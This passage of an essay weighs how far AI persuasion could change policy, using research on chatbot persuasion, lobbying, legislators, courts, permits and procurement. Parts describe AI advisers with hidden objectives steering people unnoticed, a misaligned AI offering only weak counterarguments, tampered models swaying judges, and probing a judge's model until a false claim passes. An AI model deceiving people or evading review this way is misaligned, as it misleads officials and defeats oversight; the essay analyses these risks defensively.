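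*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold. If 20 percent of people would have chosen it anyway, 56 to 67 percent chose it after the advice. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment doesn't compare AI with trained humans, but it shows that people can follow bad advice without noticing.

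These results count against the persuasion half of the prediction, at least for short, low-stakes text conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people are more careful with their life savings than with a virtual fund, and consult a spouse or a bank before acting. They may be right, but a prediction about what AI can do shouldn't depend on someone else being there to stop it.

### Skill without an audience

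Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, judged AI to be somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments alone would suggest. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include holding attention, building relationships and shaping what large groups believe, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to a limited number of contrived experiments.

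That is a reasonable summary of what AI has achieved, but achievement depends on opportunity as well as skill. A skilled canvasser whom nobody let through the door would also have little effect on an election. The experiments are probably more informative than the midterms about how a persuader would do once a minister had agreed to listen.

Simon considers it easy to make a message persuasive, but hard to get someone's attention and change a view they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge similar barriers, since platforms can keep out unverified AI accounts and it is hard to get people to have a 14-minute conversation without paying them. They add that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more.

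Better models might not change this much. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. On that trend, a hundredfold increase would add about 3 points, which in the texting campaign would mean only 50 to 100 more people per million. However, the trend covers only conversations that have already started, so it doesn't show whether a better model could get more people to start one.

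An opening text has to persuade people to reply, and the experiments don't test this step because their participants have already agreed to take part. If a better opening message raised the reply rate from 1.7 to 17 percent, the campaign would convert 3,600 to 7,100 people per million. But rivals would copy a message that worked so well, and because attention would still be scarce, voters who received a dozen such texts might go back to ignoring them all.

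Attention is less scarce where people come to the AI themselves, as when an official asks it for a briefing. None of the experiments covers that situation. Even Kalla's participants, who used a chatbot for eight weeks, were not relying on it to run an office. The weak results of AI texting and propaganda so far are therefore a poor guide to how well a stronger system could persuade an official who already trusts it. Researchers could test this with people who have used an AI at work for a year. They could have the AI recommend a harmless but inferior option, then compare these people's responses with those of people who get the same advice from a colleague.

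## Whether changed opinion changes policy

A campaign that changed people's opinions would still need politicians to act on them. Political scientists have studied this step by comparing US opinion polls with later federal policy, and by running experiments on legislators.

### What became of 1,779 proposals

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, whose household income was about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which side major interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years.

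Support from middle-income people, the affluent or interest groups predicts policy change when each group is considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put all three in one statistical model, middle-income support lost almost all its effect. With the other two neutral, a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether hardly any or most middle-income people favoured it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

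Even without this adjustment, public support often fails to change policy. Changes favored by a narrow majority happened about 30 percent of the time, and those favored by 80 percent of the public happened about 43 percent of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this to obstacles in American institutions, such as the separation of powers and a two-chamber Congress. Tsebelis's model would predict the same pattern. It also helps anyone who wants to block a change, because a majority that opposes one usually gets its way.

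Gilens and Page's estimates give a rough idea of what mass persuasion could achieve. If a persuader raised support for a proposal among the affluent from 50 to 70 percent, a shift about as large as the biggest in the chatbot experiments, the proposal's chance of adoption would rise from about 30 to 39 percent. Even that increase assumes that every affluent adult had the conversation, that the effect lasted until Congress acted, and that politicians were responding to opinion rather than to something correlated with it.

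### Whose opinion has to move

The main criticism of Gilens and Page is that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to estimate each group's influence separately. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. The government made 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent wanted and 26 percent of those that only the middle wanted.

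However, counting how often people get the policies they want doesn't show whether changing their opinions would change policy. People can get what they want because politicians listen to them, or because politicians listen to somebody who happens to agree with them. Gilens and Page call the second case "democracy by coincidence". In that case, changing middle-income opinion but not affluent opinion would not change policy. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied to Gilens that equal treatment of the two groups, on the proposals where they differed, would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. That is a good reason to doubt that the middle class suffered much from being ignored, but the estimate is based on the opinions people held at the time, so it doesn't show what would happen if a persuader changed them.

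Gilens had earlier tried to separate the groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can hide the influence of poorer people. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. In Gilens's data, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do tend to pass more often at any given level of support, perhaps because other powerful people like them too. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of adoption looked like this, with equal numbers of proposals behind each figure in the middle two columns:

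| Support among the poor | Proposals the affluent like more | Proposals the poor like more | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | none | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | none | 30% | 30% |

Within either set of proposals, when support from the poor is 30 percentage points higher, the chance of adoption is 10 points higher. In the last column, their support seems to make no difference.

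When Enns allowed for this in the real data, support among the poor did predict adoption. The 2014 model used all the proposals, so it avoids this mistake, but Enns finds that its results depend on an estimate of measurement error that nobody can verify. In simulated data where politicians listened only to the affluent, poor people's support still predicted policy because the two groups' opinions were so similar, so Enns doesn't conclude that the poor have influence. When Enns treated the public as a single group, policy seemed to follow public opinion and interest groups about equally.

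The statistician Andrew Gelman wondered how much this changes politically. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), an exchange with Enns, he found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile of income and the very top. Enns agreed, but pointed out that these data can't show it, because people at the 90th percentile are a poor stand-in for billionaires. A family of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could have an income at that level.

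The claim that ordinary people have no influence on policy no longer has good support, though nobody has shown how much influence they do have. The criticisms don't affect the 43 percent figure, which doesn't depend on how a model divides influence among groups. The dispute matters most to a persuader who can reach only some people. A campaign that won over only low-income voters might have very little effect on policy, but if a popular chatbot persuaded rich and poor alike, its effect wouldn't depend on which group politicians listened to.

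### Ninety-eight fights in Washington

If interest groups matter so much, a persuader might do better by lobbying. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tested what lobbying achieves on 98 issues. To avoid choosing only prominent issues, they asked lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. The issues therefore ranged from normal trade relations with China to payments for clinical social workers who treat people in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

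Policy changed on 30 to 40 percent of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. They compared the sides on several measures of resources, such as lobbying budgets and campaign donations. The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the measure. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

This is partly because a strong push for change attracts strong opponents. In the China fight, the Democrats' entire whip organisation in the House worked against the trade bill, and lost to a side backed by the White House, three former presidents and many businesses. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The status quo survived on six of the seven issues where its defenders had the advantage. Policy changed on five of the twelve where the challengers had it, which is hardly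 better than the rate for all issues.

Of the issues in the study, those twelve most resemble a world in which one side has a much better AI. They suggest that being much stronger than the opposition is often not enough to win. But twelve cases are few, and the study measured strength by money, staff, members and hired former officials. A lobbyist who was far better at finding arguments or deals might have won more often than one with a far bigger budget.

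Having the president's support made much more difference than having money. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated each side's chances after two years, with other factors constant:

| What differs | Outcome | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders are rich rather than poor in resources | Defenders keep the status quo | 76% | 94% |
| Challengers are rich rather than poor in resources | Challengers get some change | 17% | 32% |
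| The administration pushes for change | Defenders keep the status quo | 88% | 29% |
| The administration defends the status quo | Challengers get some change | 24% | 6% |

(Rich and poor here mean the 80th and 20th percentiles of a side's resources compared with its opponents'.)

Resources add roughly as many percentage points for challengers as for defenders. Defenders have the advantage because they start far ahead, as one would expect if veto points help persuaders block change.

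The figures for the administration support the view that a capable persuader can get past veto points, because winning over one president, or the few people a president listens to, could do more to change policy than outspending everyone in Washington. The figures may overstate a president's influence, since presidents can choose fights they expect to win. Even so, of the twelve issues where the administration opposed the status quo, only seven changed significantly within two years.

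A persuader might not need to win over the highest-level officials first. Committee chairs and senior agency officials were among the few allies whose support was associated with success, while allies at the highest level often cancelled out because both sides had them. About 40 percent of the advocates in the study were themselves government officials. A committee chair who takes advice from an AI may therefore already be lobbying colleagues, and the chair's opinion has more influence than a constituent's.

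### Waiting for an opening

Policy rarely changed, but when advocates succeeded, it tended to change significantly. A likely reason is that officials have little attention to spare. They leave most policies alone for years, and when they reopen one, the people who have been waiting want more than a small adjustment.

One of the 98 issues shows that an industry can get its way by waiting for a new president. In 1997 a lawyer at the Interior Department issued an opinion, with President Clinton's approval, that an 1872 law allowed mining companies only one ore-processing site for each claim. The industry asked Congress to undo the opinion and won in the Senate but not in the House. By the end of 1999 it had got an exemption for a single mine in Washington state. George W. Bush took office in 2001, and his appointees rescinded the whole policy without needing the House's agreement.

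A patient persuader can improve its odds by trying repeatedly. Suppose a proposal has a 24 percent chance in each two-year Congress, the estimate for challengers when the administration doesn't oppose them. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten years would be about 75 percent. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, since some refusals are firm. Still, an AI could keep a bill drafted and its evidence and list of possible allies current for a decade at little cost, which would help with the plan in the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* to wait for a crisis.

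Opponents can also wait. The limit on mining sites that environmentalists had praised lasted about four years. Waiting is also easier for a lobbyist, who needs only a few willing officials at the right moment, than for a campaign that has to keep renewing public support.

### Phone calls to Michigan legislators

Legislators can also fail to follow public opinion because they don't know what it is. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They then gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

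Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that the original analysis did not account for legislators sharing the information with colleagues. If legislators did share it, the two halves may have ended up more alike, and the comparison could have missed part of the effect.

The researchers got this result by reporting opinions that voters already held, without changing any of them. A persuader whose side is already popular could therefore do well by commissioning honest surveys, while one whose side is unpopular would have a reason to fake them, at least until a rival commissioned its own.

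*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes a Michigan experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators got calls from constituents about a particular bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was, according to *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015). The forum post *Writing Your Representatives* reports that the legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls each, and that the study was too small to show whether more calls worked better. An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found an effect of 20 points from an average of three messages.

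These effects are very large for so little effort. Suppose a bill has 45 expected votes in a chamber of 100. If the Michigan result carried over, 22 calls to each member, or 2,200 in all, would raise that to about 57 and pass the bill. Texting a million voters might change a few hundred people's answers, and most of those people would never contact anyone. A persuader with a few hundred committed supporters would probably do better to ask them to phone legislators than to ask them to persuade other people.

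In the public-opinion studies, by contrast, politicians seem hard to influence. This is partly because the legislators in Michigan had a bill in front of them, whereas most proposals never get that far. Suppose one proposal in five reaches a final vote and half of those pass, so that 10 percent succeed. A persuader who won every final vote would raise this only to 20 percent. The other 80 percent die earlier because a chair never schedules them or nobody in power takes an interest, so phone calls about a vote come too late to help them.

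The researchers also faced little competition. Judging by the lobbying study, a flood of calls for a bill would ordinarily prompt its opponents to organise calls against it. If those calls work equally well, the effects might roughly cancel, and the advantage would return to the opponents, who need to win in only one chamber.

### Letters from a machine

An AI could write to legislators directly, without recruiting callers. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would answer. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest.

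Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that legislators' reply rates to AI-written and student-written letters differed by only 2 percent overall, and didn't differ at all on three of the issues. This shows that many offices treated the two kinds of letters much the same, but not that either kind changed a vote, because a legislator can reply politely without committing to anything.

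Today's models write far better than GPT-3 did, so staff would find it even harder to recognize AI-written letters by reading them. But staff also now know that such letters exist. Three emails may have moved votes in New Hampshire because an email from a constituent was a fairly good sign that somebody cared enough to write. If legislators come to assume that machines write these emails, three of them should count for less, even when they come from real constituents. Phone calls could also lose influence as AI voices improve.

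We therefore can't infer from these experiments what a long campaign of AI messages would achieve, because each measured how legislators responded to a channel they still mostly trusted. Legislators who stopped trusting it would probably rely more on people they already know, such as colleagues, local party figures and their own staff. An AI that wrote to the office as a stranger would then lose influence, while one that drafted the staff's briefings could gain it.

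## How courts, permit agencies and procurement offices filter persuasion

Judges, permit officers and procurement staff usually have to justify a decision with evidence in a file, and people who dislike the decision can often read the file and challenge it. A legislator, by contrast, can support a water system because a friend recommended it or because a few dozen constituents phoned.

### The losing bidder goes to court

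A firm that lost the bidding for a city's water system and wants a judge to cancel the contract must first show that it may sue. In US federal courts, it must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A firm that might have won the contract can usually show this, but a resident who merely thinks the city chose badly usually can't, however well they argue.

The firm then makes its case in writing, with documents and sworn statements. The city's lawyers, whose job is to find whatever the firm left out, get a copy and time to answer. Neither side may discuss the merits privately with the judge. The judge normally explains a major ruling publicly, and the loser can appeal. Appeal judges generally work from the same record, so the firm can't win them over with new evidence.

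Persuasion can still affect which witness a judge believes, how the judge reads an ambiguous clause, and whether the judge thinks stopping work would do more harm than letting it continue. A better advocate, human or AI, should win more of these disputes, and appeal courts often defer to the first judge on them. But even an excellent advocate can do little about a missed deadline, a signed document that contradicts the client, or a clear precedent from a higher court.

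The ban on private contact with judges has a gap because it was written with people in mind. If a judge asks an AI model to summarise the filings, neither side sees the conversation or can reply to it. The model's developer usually has no stake in the case. But a developer with a stake, or someone who had tampered with the model's training, could influence the judge privately, which the parties' own lawyers cannot do.

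### A permit for the reservoir

In the United States, a dam that would fill a stream or wetland generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The state also certifies that the project will meet water quality standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency can rule out the site. If an endangered fish lives there, wildlife officials assess whether the dam would threaten its survival. Each body applies its own legal test, so even if a mayor convinced all of them that the city badly needs water, the wildlife officials might still have to conclude that the dam would threaten the fish's survival.

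The Corps also has to study the environmental effects, announce the application and invite comments. A comment matters mostly for what it adds to the record. If an opponent shows that the city's forecast of river flow leaves out dry years, officials need an answer, because a judge may later check whether they had one. Judges who review a permit mostly check that the agency followed the required steps, considered the relevant facts and gave an explanation that fits the record, not whether the dam is a good idea.

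How closely courts review agency decisions can change. In May 2025, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah, that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how broad and detailed an environmental study must be. Persuading the agency therefore becomes more useful, because a court is less likely to overturn its judgment.

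The greatest opportunity for persuasion is before the public sees a draft. Applicants meet officials early, and they often pay the consultants who do much of the study. Someone has to decide which other sites are realistic alternatives and estimate how fast the city's demand for water will grow, and those judgments can determine the result.

An agency may also fail to check what consultants give it. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The firm had used AI on the report, which cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A government department had already published the report when a university researcher noticed the errors. The report was about welfare rules, but permit agencies rely on consultants in much the same way.

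### A contract for the pumps

When a city buys pumps, its officials publish what they need and how they will score the offers. Suppliers submit sealed bids by a deadline, and a panel scores them. One official defines the need, others choose the winner, and another approves payment, so no single person can decide where the money goes. Auditors may examine the purchase afterwards.

Scoring limits what a persuader gains by convincing one member of the panel. Suppose a contract for pumps is scored with 60 points for price and 40 for quality. One supplier bids $100 million, and the panel rates its pumps at 70 percent for quality. A rival bids $115 million and is rated at 85 percent. The lower bid receives all 60 points for price, and the rival's receives proportionally fewer.

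| What happens | Cheaper bid | Dearer bid |
|---|---|---|
| The panel scores as above | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| One of five panel members gives the dearer bid full marks for quality | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Two of the five do | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Nobody changes a score, but price and quality count for 50 points each | 85.0 | 86.0 |

The more expensive supplier could win by persuading two panel members, but an auditor might question their unusual scores. It could instead persuade one official, months earlier, that quality deserves half the points. That would look like an ordinary policy choice, and it might be a good one. An AI that helped officials draft the criteria would be involved at the stage when small changes are hardest to detect.

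Losing bidders, who know the market and have money at stake, provide another check. In US federal procurement, they can protest to the Government Accountability Office. A prompt protest normally halts the contract while the office decides, which it must do within 100 days. In recent years about half of protesters have obtained some relief, often because the agency corrected a mistake before the office ruled.

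But a supplier can't easily protest a purchase made without a competition. In a sole-source award, officials buy from one company without inviting others, which is reasonable if only that company can do the work. A persuader then only has to convince officials that no other company can. Officials can get nearly the same result in what looks like an open competition by requiring, for example, a pump fitting that only one company makes. Emergency purchases weaken the checks further, because there is no time for bids.

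Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government created a fast lane for suppliers of protective equipment whom politicians and officials had recommended. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten companies in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. Some of the recommended companies may have been better suppliers. A member of the House of Lords recommended PPE Medpro, which sold the government 25 million surgical gowns. In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million because the company had not shown that the gowns had been through a validated sterilisation process. The company had gone into administration the day before, so the government may recover little of the money.

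### Why one convinced official isn't enough

Courts, permit agencies and procurement offices replace one person's conviction with tests that several people must be able to check. Those people have different incentives, and some are adversaries. The opposing lawyer wants to win, the losing bidder wants the contract, and the appeal judge doesn't want to defend a ruling that makes no sense. Charm or an appeal to somebody's ambitions may work on one of them, but good evidence has a better chance of surviving examination by all of them.

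If four people review a filing and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a false claim, all four will miss it only 0.16 percent of the time, or once in 625 filings. This assumes that all four check the claim and that their mistakes are unrelated. Evidence from real courts gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

### When nobody argues back

In millions of US court cases a year, the defendant never responds, so the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments that the Superior Court of Los Angeles granted to companies that buy and collect old debts. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases there. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements.

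Four percent of the judgments had defects that should have prevented them, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10 percent should have been for less money, and 32 percent contained errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct first. In one sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious kind. The debt buyers filed the forms with no opponent there to contest them, so they did not have to persuade the court of anything false.

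This is a poor guide to a lawsuit over a billion-dollar water system, where both sides can afford lawyers, but a better one to the many small decisions people make about a large project, such as routine permits and minor purchases.

### Open to influence, but by what?

Judges also respond to things that have no place in the record. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) recounts a well-known study of Israeli parole boards, which found that the chance of a favourable ruling was about 65 percent just after a food break and fell to nearly zero before the next one. Hunger may not be the main reason. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a reply by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who attributed much of the pattern to the nonrandom order of the cases. It also cites a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the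 week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

Other findings about judges would be more useful to a persuader, who can't arrange a football defeat. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews experiments in which the framing of a question swayed professional judges, and an early number pulled their estimates towards it (anchoring). In one study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. US federal courts list up to thirteen factors for deciding whether one trademark is confusingly like another, yet only two appear to affect the results.

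The reasons a judge publishes may therefore not be the ones that moved the judge. Appeal courts are good at catching rulings with bad reasons, but they will often uphold a ruling that came from bias if its stated reasons are adequate. An AI that had read all of a judge's opinions could work out which two factors mattered to that judge and devote the whole brief to them, as skilled lawyers already try to do.

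The evidence on algorithmic advice is more reassuring, at least for simple algorithms. Many American courts give judges an algorithm's score for the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or commit another crime. In the first randomised trial with real cases, judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70 percent of the time, but they made no more or fewer errors about who would reoffend than judges who didn't see it. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most, and that judges don't seem to use them as a substitute for thinking. One study found that the tools' influence declined over time.

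But a judge who disagrees with a risk score can easily ignore it, because the score can't respond to objections. The scores in these studies mostly came from simple statistical formulas with a few inputs, such as age and criminal record. An assistant that drafts a plausible ruling, explains it and replies to each doubt is harder to ignore, and these studies didn't test one.

### Invented cases in real rulings

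AI models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers sometimes cite them without checking. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. A snapshot of Charlotin's database from May 2026 lists 1,398 cases, and the legal software company Vaquill reported 2,184 by 10 October. In Canada, Law360 Canada separately counted seven decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024 and 80 in 2025.

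The entries include only errors that somebody noticed, so a rising total could mean more errors, better checking or both. We can't tell from it how many invented cases courts have relied on without anyone noticing. Most entries concern lawyers or people representing themselves, but the few that concern judges are more worrying.

In Georgia, Hannah Payne asked for a new trial after a murder conviction. A prosecutor opposed the request in a brief written with the help of AI, then drafted most of the trial judge's order denying it. Both documents cited cases that don't exist or don't support the point. In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court threw out the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months (*Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, FindLaw). It also barred lawyers for either side from preparing the new order. Judges often let the winning side draft an order to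 save time. Here, the AI's errors passed from the brief into the ruling because the judge, who should have checked the draft, signed it with the errors still in it.

In July 2025, the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Wingate later said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for an early draft, which the court issued by mistake. Lawyers for the state pointed out errors within two days, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist.

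In October 2026 an appeals court threw out Wingate's later injunction and gave the case to another judge. It relied on these errors and on what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The opposing lawyers did their job almost at once and the appeal also worked, but the appeals ruling came fifteen months after the first order, which would have been long enough for someone who only wanted to delay a law for a year.

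Tribunals outside the United States have had similar trouble. Charlotin's database lists an arbitrator's award that a Quebec court annulled in April 2026 for relying on authorities that did not exist. It also records an allegation, not yet proved, that an Indian company tribunal quoted invented Supreme Court judgments. India's Supreme Court has asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations.

Courts can give lawyers more reason to check AI-generated citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because a lawyer had filed false AI-generated citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate.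 It also cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialised legal research tools, so lawyers using these products still needed to check the results.

A clerk with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. It takes much longer to check whether the case supports the point, or whether the brief left out a better one. An AI trying to mislead a court would have little reason to invent cases, because it could cite real ones selectively, and the new rules would catch few of those filings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI models took the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears procurement disputes. They failed, but one judge said that their work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Today's models are much better, so their mistakes are probably rarer and even harder to find.

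### Several reviewers, one model

An opposing lawyer is a good check partly because they approach the case differently. That advantage shrinks if both lawyers ask the same AI. In June 2026, a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after learning that both had used AI to argue it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

This kind of correlated failure would undo most of the benefit of having several reviewers, because they would act as a single veto player, much like the 70 officials who all followed the mayor. If the four people who each miss a false claim 20 percent of the time all accept the verdict of one equally fallible AI, the claim gets past all of them 20 percent of the time, instead of the 0.16 percent expected if they judged independently. Even if the AI misses only 2 percent of false claims, a false claim still gets past the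 four about twelve times as often as it would get past four independent people.

Anyone with access to the judge's AI model could also test a hundred versions of an argument on it before the hearing, which they couldn't do with the judge. If each version had an independent 2 percent chance of getting a false claim past the model, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Real versions would resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but a persuader could keep rewriting the most promising ones.

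The reviewers might not realise what had happened. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when many people rely on a few similar models, their agreement can come from the models' shared assumptions rather than from shared evidence. In *Powerful misaligned AIs*, a politician's sources all trace back to one AI. When the politician asks it for the evidence on the other side, it supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. A permit officer could be in the same position if one model had helped write the consultant's study, the public comments and the agency's summary of both.

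AI can still help reviewers. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases, half with an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the file. The students with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. On most of the legal requirements, students working with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, perhaps because they made different errors, though the difference could be due to chance. But the students had up to ten minutes per case, and a court attorney with four minutes might check less.

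The students' advantage depended on reading both the file and the AI's answer. An agency could preserve that advantage by having one reviewer reach a conclusion before seeing any AI advice. It could also give different models to the staff who draft decisions and the staff who check them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from a range of suppliers, which makes the procurement office's choice of software important to every office that uses it. But models from different companies often learn from much the same text and may share blind spots. Before paying for two models, officials could plant known errors in some old files and check whether both miss the same ones, in which case the second would add little protection.

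## Why large public projects fail: the record and the rival explanations

A large public project has to win over voters and legislators and also get through courts, permit agencies and procurement offices. People who doubt that persuasion achieves much often cite such projects, because their backers frequently win the public argument, the money and the formal decision, yet the projects still end up late, over budget or unbuilt. California's voters approved a high-speed railway in 2008, and it still carries no passengers.

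A large public project that failed is evidence of a limit on persuasion only if someone's refusal caused the failure, rather than a bad estimate or poor management.

### Sixteen thousand projects

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades recording the planned and actual costs of large projects. His database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* Slightly under half finished on budget. Only 8.5 percent finished both on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent of all projects did so and delivered the promised benefits, as Flyvbjerg says in Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*.

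In these shares, a project that opened a month late counts the same as one that cost twice its budget. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives average overruns, which are more informative and exclude inflation.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Water | 20% |
| Roads | 16% |
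| Solar power | 1% |

A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders get much more practice than nuclear builders do. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a British parliamentary report on a planned nuclear plant, says no comparable station anywhere has been on time and on budget.

Flyvbjerg used only projects with data he could get and trust, so his sample is not random. He argues that it makes large projects look better than they are, because well-run projects keep better data. But scandals also attract auditors, who publish a lot of data, so the bias could go in either direction.

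*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) compares Flyvbjerg's views with those of Peter Love, who puts more weight on changes to the plan and on work that builders have to redo. Love and a colleague have also argued that overruns look much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract. Suppose a government approves a bridge at $1 billion, signs a contract for $1.4 billion and finally pays $1.5 billion. The overrun is 50 percent measured from the approval but only about 7 percent measured from the contract. The approved figure is the better starting point for judging persuasion, because veto players heard it before they agreed.

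Flyvbjerg's best-known statistic was also an oversimplification. In a 2017 article for the Cato Institute, he estimated that one megaproject in a thousand succeeds. He multiplied a one-in-ten chance of meeting the budget by the same chance for the schedule and for the benefits. This assumes the three are unrelated, but a late project usually costs more because people have to be paid for longer. The later count of 0.5 percent is five times his estimate.

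A bigger problem for the question of vetoes is that Flyvbjerg's averages leave out projects that were never finished. He needs a final cost to calculate an overrun, so a solar farm that neighbours stop at the planning stage is never counted. The table would look much the same in a country where vetoes stopped half of all proposals as in one where they stopped none.

### Why the estimates come out too low

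Flyvbjerg mainly blames the forecasts. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes optimism bias, in which planners deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately understate costs or risks to get a project approved. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg proposes that optimism bias matters most in small projects that senior people ignore, while strategic misrepresentation matters most in big projects they care about.

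In a 2013 newspaper column about a San Francisco bus terminal that was about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that the first budget is really just a down payment. He said people would never approve anything if they knew the true cost, so the trick is to dig a hole so big that somebody has to pay to fill it.

Competition for funding rewards promoters who understate costs. Suppose two projects will each cost $10 billion. The first would bring $12 billion in benefits, and its promoter honestly reports a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2. The second would bring only $9 billion, but its promoter claims it will cost $6 billion, which makes the ratio 1.5. If the ministry's rule is to fund the project with the higher ratio, it picks the second and pays $10 billion for $9 billion of benefits, without anyone having used a veto.

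Flyvbjerg's main evidence that planners understate costs deliberately is that their forecasts don't improve, although people who make honest mistakes ought to learn from them. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and two colleagues found that planners had underestimated costs in nine cases out of ten, and that the underestimation had not decreased in 70 years.

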